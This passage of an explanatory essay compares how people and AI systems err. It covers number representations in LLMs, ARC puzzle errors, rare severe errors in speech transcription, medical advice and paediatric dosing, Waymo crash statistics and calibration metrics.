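Levy and Geva also had Llama pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds. A system that compared approximate sizes would find 121 and 921 much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122. People show this effect of distance even with written digits. In a 1967 experiment that Eriksson and Lindskog describe, Moyer and Landauer found that people picked the larger digit faster when the two were far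 apart, such as 1 and 9, than when they were close, such as 4 and 5.

To find out what lay behind the errors, Levy and Geva trained probes, which are small models that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Their probes placed each digit on a circle with ten positions, like a clock face with ten hours. The digit t has the coordinates

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. Averaged over most of each model's layers, they read every digit correctly for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, another small model. A probe that read the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

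A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Levy and Geva also changed the model's internal activity. They moved one digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example, and had the model add zero to the altered number. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable change that treated the number as a point on a straight line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digits therefore affect the model's answer, though Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may represent numbers in other ways.

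Later work supports that possibility. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier probes didn't suit the wave-like patterns that models use to represent numbers. They designed a probe for those patterns and read whole values with near-perfect accuracy from the input embeddings of several open models. An input embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token before any processing. So a probe can fail to find a number's whole value even when the embedding contains it. They also found that the precision of these embeddings accounts for a large share of models' errors in elementary arithmetic.

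Models sometimes give a wrong answer after having the right result internally. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) followed values through the layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the successive stages in which it processes a prompt. A probe could read the correct result at some point in 94.4% of the divisions the model got wrong, 56.8% of the subtractions and 26.3% of the multiplications, but a later layer then replaced it. For division, removing any one of the three layers most often responsible reduced errors by between 27% and 64%. The internal value also tended to move gradually towards the right answer from layer to layer, which resembles refining an estimate.

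Models may mix the two notions of distance. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* asked LLMs how similar pairs of whole numbers were. A combination of edit distance and logarithmic numeric distance captured their judgements. Context could reduce the influence of edit distance but not remove it. The mixture also affected the models' decisions in a realistic task.

Levy and Geva's finding about where the errors fall still stands, but later work undermines the idea that models make such errors because they represent individual digits rather than whole values. Levy and Geva also had the models answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out the columns or run a short program, which should remove many of these errors, and the remaining errors could follow a different pattern.

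### Remembering numbers

People also make digit errors with written numbers. Eriksson and Lindskog had 1,080 American adults read a page of a comic story online. The page said how many baseball caps an alien had collected or, in a second experiment, how many grains of sand. This was the only number on the page, and it was between 193 and 975. After about five minutes of unrelated questions, participants had to recall the number or give their best estimate. The researchers analysed 1,028 answers.

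People recalled the number exactly far more often than they would have if they remembered only its approximate size. In that case, the same noise would produce both right and wrong answers, and large errors would mean very few exact answers. In the first experiment, the errors had a standard deviation of 255. Normally distributed noise of that size would put an answer within half a unit of the truth, and so make it exactly right, only 0.16% of the time, but 37.9% of people recalled the number exactly. In the second experiment, the predicted share was 0.20% and the actual share was 46%. The logarithmic version of the model did no better.

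Some people evidently remembered some of the digits and forgot others. In each experiment, among people who got the hundreds digit wrong and gave a tens digit other than zero, 38% still got the tens digit right. Guessing would have produced about 11%, so these results count against the simpler explanation that some people remembered the whole number and the rest guessed.

Eriksson and Lindskog propose that people remember each digit separately and guess the ones they have lost. If i is the digit on the page, the chance that a person recalls digit j is

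P(j | i) = qⱼ + (1 − q) when j = i, and P(j | i) = qⱼ otherwise

where q is the chance that the person has lost the digit, and qⱼ is the chance that they lose it and guess j. The guess doesn't depend on the lost digit, so 9 is as likely as 2 to turn into 1. Because a guess can fall far below a 9 but not below a 0, the average error should drop by q for each step up in the true digit. For the hundreds digit, the model predicted a slope of −0.36 in the first experiment and −0.27 in the second, and the researchers measured −0.33 and −0.20.

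How the story presented the number affected which digits people got wrong. In the first experiment, people who saw numerals got the hundreds digit right 75% of the time, against 56% for the tens and 55% for the units. People who read the number in words scored 54%, 52% and 54%. Eriksson and Lindskog think that numerals draw attention to the first digit, which carries most of the information about size. This gives people some protection against the largest errors. Llama seems to have had no such protection when it compared numbers, since it made at least as many errors when they differed in the hundreds as when they didn't.

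The evidence has some gaps. Participants were online and could have taken notes, which would raise the share of exact answers but wouldn't explain the slopes. The study also reanalysed data from 127 second-graders who had listened to stories with several numbers in each. When these children got the hundreds digit wrong, they got the tens digit right 12% of the time. Guessing would produce about the same rate, so the result fits either account.

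The experiments suggest that the task affects the size of errors at least as much as whether a person or a model does it. Someone who estimates a crowd at 800 is judging a quantity and will usually be off by a moderate percentage. Copying, typing or remembering 833 means handling symbols, and the result can be 633 or 383. The pupil who got 325 for 403 − 128 made an error of this kind. People can catch some of these errors by checking the result against a rough estimate, but many don't check. We can learn little about how people and models differ by comparing human estimates with a model's sums, because the tasks differ too.

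### Categories as a tree

Labels such as "daisy" can't be subtracted from one another, so researchers need another way to measure how far apart they are. One way is to arrange the labels in a tree and count the levels from the right label up to the first group that also contains the wrong one. In a simple tree, a dalmatian belongs to the dogs, dogs to the mammals and mammals to the animals. Calling a dalmatian a poodle is then an error of one level, calling it a cat is two, and calling it a goldfish is three. Image recognition researchers already had a tree to use, because ImageNet took its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns this way.

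The distance of an error in a tree doesn't always match how absurd people find it. Among Firestone's examples, the overturned school bus that a network labelled a snowplow is a fairly near miss in most sensible trees, since both are large road vehicles. The daisy labelled a jaguar is a distant error, because the two share little more than being alive. An understandable mistake can also be very distant in the tree, as when a person takes a coiled hose for a snake.

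The measure also depends on how finely the tree divides each group and on which categories the person or model can tell apart. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and someone who can't distinguish them will make many one-level errors. People could therefore have a low average distance because they confuse so many breeds, while a model that can distinguish them makes fewer of these near misses and has a higher average distance over its remaining errors. A fair comparison needs the whole distribution of distances as well as the average.

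### Coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), also called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids and the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the size of the answer and the colour of every cell rather than picking from a list of options. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the shape that differs from the others red and the rest blue.

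An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right, but a wrong answer can have anywhere from one wrong cell to all of them wrong. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 1,729 people on all 800 public puzzles and compared the wrong ones with those of two AI systems. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple text prompt, tested on 150 puzzles. The other used GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle and then took a vote, so its errors reflect the whole procedure, not just GPT-4o.

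The researchers measured the edit distance between wrong answers and the right one as a share of the grid's size. The average was 0.19 for people, Claude and the GPT-4o system, with similar standard deviations of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.18 respectively.

But the calculation included only grids of the right size. People chose the wrong height or width in 31.8% of their wrong answers on the easier half of the puzzles and 26.5% on the harder half, compared with 10.3% for Claude and 8.3% for the GPT-4o system. The measure therefore left out a much larger share of people's errors than of the models'. As a rough illustration, counting every grid of the wrong size as completely wrong would raise the averages to about 0.40 for people on the harder half, 0.27 for Claude and 0.26 for the GPT-4o system. Counting them this way is too harsh, because a grid with one extra row may be nearly right. Unlike the models,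 people also had to set the size through a menu, starting from a blank 3 × 3 grid.

The average distance between a human error and a machine error was 0.25 for both systems. LeGris and colleagues concluded that people and machines make substantially different errors, but this figure alone isn't enough to show that. If two grids are each wrong in 19% of their cells and have no wrong cells in common, they differ in 38%. A distance of 0.25 therefore suggests considerable overlap. The missing comparison is the distance between two people's wrong answers to the same puzzle. If that were also 0.25, human and machine errors would be no further apart than those of two people.

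There is better evidence that people and machines differed in how often they copied. About 10% of people's errors were copies of a grid already on the screen, usually the one they were supposed to transform, compared with 3.5% of the GPT-4o system's errors and 1.6% of Claude's. LeGris and colleagues also acknowledge that an almost correct rule can produce a grid that is far from the right one. In the puzzle with the odd shape, someone who follows the rule but picks the wrong shape will get every cell of two shapes wrong.

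### Distance between rules

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* measures how far the rule behind a wrong answer may lie from the right one. It uses the same human answers as *H-ARC*, along with answers from two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, run at three levels of reasoning effort. The models attempted only the 400 easier puzzles, ten times each.

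The method starts from a short program that solves the puzzle, written in a language with 160 basic operations on grids. The researchers give an LLM this program and one wrong answer, and it proposes changes to a few lines that might produce that answer. It makes fifteen proposals, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines. The researchers then run each altered program and keep those whose output matches the wrong answer, allowing up to two differing cells in grids of ten or more cells.

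For people, this reproduced 49.1% of the wrong answers they analysed, or 3,636 of 7,402. The shortest successful set of changes averaged 2.84 lines. On the easier puzzles, the results for people and models were as follows:

| Answerer | Right on one attempt | Near misses among wrong grids | Remaining wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 4.4% | 52.4% | 13.9 points |
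| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 10.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 7.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 4.2% | 59.3% | 21.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 2.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 points |

The near misses are grids of the right size with at most two wrong cells. The researchers removed them before the analysis because they looked like misplaced clicks. They also removed blank grids and copies. The filter removed 18% of people's wrong answers over all 800 puzzles and between 12% and 19% of the models' valid grids. This was reasonable for a study of rules, but it removed the wrong answers that were closest to the right one.

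Near misses made up 10.6% of Qwen's wrong grids and only 4.4% of people's, which contradicts the common belief about distance. They made up a larger share of GPT-OSS's wrong grids when it used more effort, so its errors moved closer to the right answer as its accuracy improved. The share depends on which failures are counted. At high effort, 411 of GPT-OSS's 1,153 failures contained no valid grid, for example because the model ran out of room before it answered. Including those failures lowers GPT-OSS's share of near misses from 7.3% to 4.7%, about the same as people's. Qwen's share falls only to 9.1%.

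The reproduction rates are harder to interpret because a match shows only that a small change to the correct program could have produced the answer, not that the person or model followed that rule. The method usually found more than one program for each human error. It may also be able to reproduce some grids that nobody would reach by reasoning, since the LLM is given the target answer and writes in a flexible language. A search through every possible one-line change produced more than nine million working programs for the 400 easier puzzles, and these matched 25.8% of people's wrong answers.

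None of the study's checks uses random answers. The researchers applied the method to correct grids and to 148 errors they had made by altering programs, and it recovered almost all of those errors. To interpret the 49% rate, they would also need to try the method on wrong grids that came from no rule. They could make these by moving shapes or swapping colours at random in the correct answer, so that the result still looked plausible. Grids of random colours would be too easy a test, because a short program would almost never produce them. The human result would be strong evidence of wrong but orderly rules if the method reproduced 10% of the plausible wrong grids, but weak evidence if it reproduced 40%.

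The other half of the errors could have several causes. Some may need more changes than the method allows. Others may come from rules more complicated than the right one, which the method tends to miss because it replaces lines and never adds any. Some people may have followed no consistent rule. This half could contain most of the largest errors, so the successful matches don't show that human or machine errors in general lie close to the right rule.

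Where the method succeeded, the wrong rules were usually simpler than the right ones. Once lines that no longer had any effect were deleted, the programs for people's errors on the easier puzzles were 19.1% shorter than the originals. The same procedure shortened programs for correct answers by 5.2%, which gives the 13.9-point difference in the table. One puzzle requires checking eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that fits. Some people's answers matched a program that applied one fixed reflection every time, which made fourteen lines unnecessary. The less accurate models' errors showed more simplification. But correct grids are a lenient comparison, because the original program already produces them. Programs for random wrong grids might also be shorter than the originals.

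Among the human errors that the method reproduced, 20.9% matched a program that was right on some of the example pairs but not all. In the puzzle with the odd shape, the most common wrong answer fitted the rule "colour the rightmost shape red", which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. The researchers compare this to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough. A further 1.7% matched a program that was right on every example but gave a different final answer. Such a rule is arguably as valid as the official one, so the answer key may be at fault. For Qwen, the share of such errors was 6.7% on puzzles that both people and models got wrong.

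The most common type of error was choosing the wrong property, such as picking a shape by its position instead of by how it differs from the others. This accounted for 45.2% of people's reproduced errors. On the shared puzzles, it accounted for 63.7% of Qwen's errors and between 42.6% and 61.6% of GPT-OSS's, rising with effort. Another 11.9% of people's reproduced errors left out part of the rule, 10.8% applied the wrong kind of transformation to the right part of the grid, and 22.3% fit no category. An LLM assigned these labels. In the test with artificial errors, the whole procedure recovered the intended category about three quarters of the time, so small differences between people and models may not be meaningful.

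The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, using counts of the operations that each altered program had gained or lost. A classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random model error as more model-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 for all models together. They scored highest for GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, at 0.68 to 0.77. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, they scored only 0.57 to 0.63, which the researchers don't consider reliably better than guessing.

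Those low scores don't show that the stronger models err just as people do. The test included little more than a hundred errors from each of the stronger configurations, and counts of operations leave out much of what a program does. Even so, people more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step (about 12% of their errors, against 2–9% for the models), and models more often added a step of arithmetic (10–16%, against about 5% for people).

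People and models differed more clearly in which puzzles they got wrong. The researchers ranked the 400 puzzles by success rate and calculated the correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model configuration, and 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of model configurations. Only about twelve people attempted each puzzle, so chance probably lowers the correlations between people and models somewhat. Three of the four configurations are also the same model at different levels of effort, so agreement among them is less surprising.

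## Rare errors with severe consequences

An error's distance from the truth is only a rough guide to the harm it does. A payment goes to a stranger whether the account number has one wrong digit or five. A hospital can give a patient the right dose of the right drug and still kill them by injecting it into the spine instead of a vein. The frequency, distance from the truth and severity of errors therefore need separate measures.

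Consider two new invented systems whose answers are numbers. System A is wrong by 1 unit in 10% of cases, and system B is wrong by 20 units in 2% of cases. B is more accurate, with 98% right answers against A's 90%. But its mean absolute error, the average distance from the truth over all answers, is four times as large:

A: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

B: 0.02 × 20 = 0.40

The root mean square error gives large errors more weight, because it squares each error before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

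A: √(0.10 × 1²) = 0.32

B: √(0.02 × 20²) = 2.83

Which system does more harm depends on what the answers are used for. If they are patient numbers, any wrong number opens another patient's record, so A will cause five times as many mix-ups as B. If they are lengths for a joint that tolerates an error of 2 mm, A's errors do no harm and each of B's ruins a piece. Because A makes five times as many errors, B does more harm in total when its average error is more than five times as harmful as A's.

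### Measuring the tail

Several statistics describe the largest errors directly. One is a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which is the error size that 99% of cases don't exceed. Another is the average error over the worst 1% of cases, a type of measure that financial risk managers call expected shortfall.

| Measure of error size | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 1 | 0 |
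| 99th percentile | 1 | 20 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1 | 20 |

B's 95th percentile error is 0 because only 2% of its answers are wrong. Any quantile can miss errors beyond it. If B were wrong by 20 units in only 0.5% of cases, its 99th percentile error would also fall to 0, while the average error in its worst 1% of cases would still be 10. But that average depends on very few cases. In a test of 1,000 items, the worst 1% is only ten items, so one odd item can change the result a lot.

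Small tests often miss the tail altogether. B has a 36% chance of getting all the items right in a test of 50, and A has less than a 1% chance. In general, if an error has probability p in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate after a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation works when the error rate is small. After 100 cases without a severe error, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 cases it is 0.3%. The true rate could be far lower, but a tester can't establish that from these results. By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

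### Invented passages in transcripts

Whisper, the speech recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes speech extremely well but occasionally invents text, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). The paper cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

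These figures amount to roughly 50 harmful transcripts in 13,000 clips. Someone who tried the system on 200 similar clips would have had almost an even chance of seeing no harmful transcripts.

The usual score for speech recognition barely registers such errors. It is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

In a 1,000-word transcript, an invented ten-word threat raises the word error rate by one percentage point, the same as ten missing instances of "the". The rate is undefined for recordings without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore tests these recordings separately and counts any text as an error. It cites a measurement by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings.

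Most of that text would do little harm. It often consisted of repeated acknowledgements, filler words, applause markers or phrases typical of subtitles. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled the most common phrases into a list that software can use to remove them. Such a list should work best on frequent, harmless made-up phrases, and is unlikely to contain a false accusation that occurs only once.

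The rate also depends heavily on the recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for large-v3 on their own recordings without speech, more than twice the earlier figure. Adjusting the model's internal activity lowered the rate to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

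Newer systems share the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, on a set of files its developers put together.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that a system's average accuracy doesn't determine how often it invents text. Its modified version of Whisper produced over 80% less invented text on recordings without speech, while its accuracy on speech stayed the same. A buyer who compared only the two versions' word error rates would miss this improvement.

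Human transcribers mishear words, skip passages and guess at unclear ones, but there is no matching count of how often they invent something harmful. A person is unlikely to transcribe the sound of a closing door as a thank-you to viewers, so the machine's error is unusual in kind. But we can't tell from this which transcripts do more harm overall, because a person can also do great harm by dropping the word "not" from a witness statement. A fair comparison would give professional transcribers the same clips, including the silent ones, and have judges grade each error without knowing whether a person or a machine made it.

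### Harm in medical advice

Medicine has better data on severity, because doctors can grade the likely harm of a recommendation. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed possible actions for each case, 4,249 in total, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that omitting the action could cause harm (an error of omission), and 3 or less means that taking it could cause harm (an error of commission). Ratings of 1 and 9 stand for severe harm, and an error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

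The 2026 version of the study covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These are harder to spot than a daisy labelled a jaguar, because an answer that leaves out one vital test can look as sensible as a complete one. Bad advice to do something can also sound reasonable. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the weaker answer, which was to go ahead with a slower infusion, preventive medicines and close monitoring.

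The test is large by the standards of the field but small for measuring rare errors. Each case comes in its original form and ten variants, for a total of 1,100 tasks, but results on versions of the same case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). After a standard correction for this correlation, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to about 115 to 185 independent ones. Even if a system made no severe errors on the test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its severe error rate would be roughly 2%.

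Wu and colleagues also tested 101 generalist doctors, who each wrote plans for six cases. They did two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The doctors scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than leading LLMs working alone.

This comparison uses a combined score instead of the rate of severe errors. The score, a severity-weighted F1, averages two quantities:

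F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Both measures weight mild items at 1, moderate items at 8 and severe items at 24. One severe omission lowers recall as much as three moderate ones, so two doctors could have the same score even if only one of them made a severe error. The result suggests that leading LLMs write better plans for these cases than generalist doctors, but it doesn't show how often the doctors' plans could have caused severe harm.

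The scoring software also often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist might arrange without writing them down or might not consider part of the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the rates as indicators for the selected cases, not as rates of harm to real patients.

Harm is hard to grade reliably. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an evaluation in which doctors judged 5–13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. It also cites a finding that LLMs used as judges hardly agreed on absolute scores, at 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *First, do NOHARM*, the software agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, but doctors had already graded the harm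 of each action, so the software had the easier job of finding those actions in the text.

### Tenfold doses

A misplaced decimal point or an extra zero can multiply a dose by ten. Over five years, staff at one children's hospital reported 252 tenfold medication errors, about 4% of all their medication reports. Morphine was the drug they reported most often. Only 22 of the reports described harm to a patient, which again shows that a large numerical error does not always cause severe harm. A survey of hospitals in Wales found 50 tenfold errors in children, 43 of them overdoses. Staff caught 30 before the child received the drug.

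HSIB, England's healthcare safety investigator at the time, describes a child who received ten times the intended dose of dalteparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The prescriber didn't make a manual change that the electronic system required, and the child was given five doses of 15,000 units over one weekend. Neither the electronic system nor the people who approved, dispensed, checked and gave the drug caught the error. A later scan showed a new bleed in the child's brain.

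Absurd doses can look normal in children's medicine because the right dose varies widely with age and weight. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes*, a specialist in children's medicines notes that adults usually get one standard dose of a drug such as paracetamol, so a wrong one stands out. The error is even easier to make with drugs sold in strengths that differ by a factor of ten. Pharmacy Times' *preventing 10fold dosage errors* describes such drugs, and a seven-year-old who took 68 doses, each ten times too large.

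Voluntary reports can't show how common such errors are, because people report only what they notice. Direct observation gives a better estimate. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers watched hospital staff give 180 doses during staged emergencies. The observers found 52 errors, including 16 moderate and 6 severe ones. In 27 cases, the dose or its rate was off by more than 25%. The staff noticed only two of the 52 errors, so a reporting system would have missed nearly all of them.

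In another simulation, reported in *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, nurses prepared 20 doses in the conventional way and got 14 wrong. With the first drug, dopamine, five of the eight errors were critical overdoses, the largest about 52 times the prescribed dose. Two nurses who prepared the second drug miscalculated but got the right dose by luck, so a count of wrong doses would not have included their mistakes. None of the 20 doses prepared with the app was wrong, but by the 3/n rule, the app's true error rate could still be as high as about 15%.

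These simulations involved emergencies, time pressure and difficult arithmetic. People make extreme dosing errors less often in calmer conditions. *Potential medication dosing errors in outpatient pediatrics* examined pharmacy records for 1,933 children and found potential dosing errors for about 15% of them. Among children who weighed less than 35 kg, slightly more than 1% of doses were over twice the recommended maximum.

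Most human errors in prescribing are harmless, and a few could kill. *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients* reports on 341 wrong prescriptions, of which staff intercepted 329. Reviewers judged what the intercepted ones would have done:

| Likely result of the prescription | Share of intercepted errors |
|---|---|
| No effect on the patient | 81.4% |
| Temporary damage | 13.4% |
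| Permanent injury | 2.6% |
| Danger to life | 2.6% |

Between four and eight of these prescriptions would have killed the patient. The most dangerous were mainly overdoses, but one specified the wrong route for giving the drug.

These cases show that people make wild errors too. Trained nurses who were concentrating on the task arrived at a dose 52 times too large, which is as far off as most of the machine errors that people find absurd. The data don't show whether people make such errors more or less often than LLMs would, because nobody in these studies gave both the same prescriptions to work out.

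### Crashes by severity

Driving offers the largest comparison of people and machines by severity. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counted from police reports:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
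|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had fewer crashes of every kind in the table, and the percentage difference was greatest for the most severe crashes. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are about 183 and 1,024. Serious crashes made up 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes and 5.7% of the human drivers'. Three is a small number, but even nine serious crashes would have left Waymo's share just under 5%. This evidence goes against the common belief that severe errors make up a larger share of machines' errors than of people's.

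Better average performance came with fewer disasters here, but it might not have. A car that avoided most minor crashes but occasionally drove into a crowd could also have had a low overall crash rate.

The mix of crashes also differed. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected from the benchmark for human drivers. It had 88 injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. These front-to-rear crashes made up about half of the injury crashes that Waymo lists by type, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how many of the 88 involved someone running into the back of a Waymo car, or whether the car had braked in a way the other driver didn't expect.

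The benchmark has several limits, many of which Waymo acknowledges. It covers all drivers in the area, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. It leaves out freeways, none of the cities has much snow, and the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. Waymo's staff can also advise a car remotely in unusual situations, so the record partly reflects human help.

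The figure for serious injuries probably understates Waymo's advantage. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for any injury. Newer cars explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. All these figures come from the company or from work it cites, but other researchers can download the crash data, which come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires.

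Deaths are too rare for even this much driving to measure their rate reliably. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability through driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their best-known figure, which is that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same result, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

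Waymo's total is now close to that distance, but the calculation applies only to a record with no deaths. Showing that a car is safer than people also takes more driving than showing that it is about as safe. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

The rule also assumes that the driving stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, cites the researcher Phil Koopman's point that such assumptions are normally wrong. Its author prefers to calculate how much the miles add to the confidence engineers had before the cars went on the road. Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. An update could introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed, and that fault could affect many cars at once, whereas a driver's bad habit affects only one.

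Crash rates also leave out failures that cause harm without a collision. An automated car may stop in a clear road because it can't make sense of what is ahead, which human drivers rarely do. Waymo's comparison covers only crashes involving contact with its own car, such as another vehicle hitting the stopped car. If the stopped car delays an ambulance, or two other vehicles collide while swerving around it, the 'comparison' doesn't count the harm, however serious.

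## How confident people and models are when they are wrong

A severe error does less harm when the person or model making it is unsure, because doubt is a reason to check. A nurse who doubts her calculation of a dose can ask a colleague to repeat it before she gives the injection.

Researchers usually study confidence by asking for a probability with each answer. They then measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a person or model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Researchers also measure discrimination, which is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones.

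Take three invented systems that each answer ten questions and get six right:

- System C states 90% on five answers, of which four are right, and 60% on the other five, of which two are right.
- System D states 60% on all ten.
- System E states 99% on its six right answers and 98% on its four wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, typically ten points wide, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

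ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For system C, this gives

5/10 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 5/10 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For system C, it is

[4 × (0.9 − 1)² + 1 × (0.9 − 0)² + 2 × (0.6 − 1)² + 3 × (0.6 − 0)²] ÷ 10 = 0.225

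The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System C has 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

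| | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (0 is best) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

D is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. E is far too confident, but anyone who noticed that its 98% answers are always wrong could find all its mistakes. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so C scores slightly better than D.

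A well-calibrated system can still make confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 10,000 answers at 99% confidence, about 100 of them will be wrong. A poorly calibrated system can also have an average confidence that matches its accuracy. Suppose a system states 99% confidence on five answers and 61% on five others, and gets four right in each group. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, even though one in five of its 99% answers is wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, is 0.19.

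A system with an ECE of 0 can still be overconfident on some subjects. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with 99% confidence and gets 990 right. Its ECE is 0, even if all ten errors fall among 20 questions on one subject. Someone who asks only about that subject will find that half of the answers are wrong, though the system gave each one with 99% confidence.

### What people get wrong about their own knowledge

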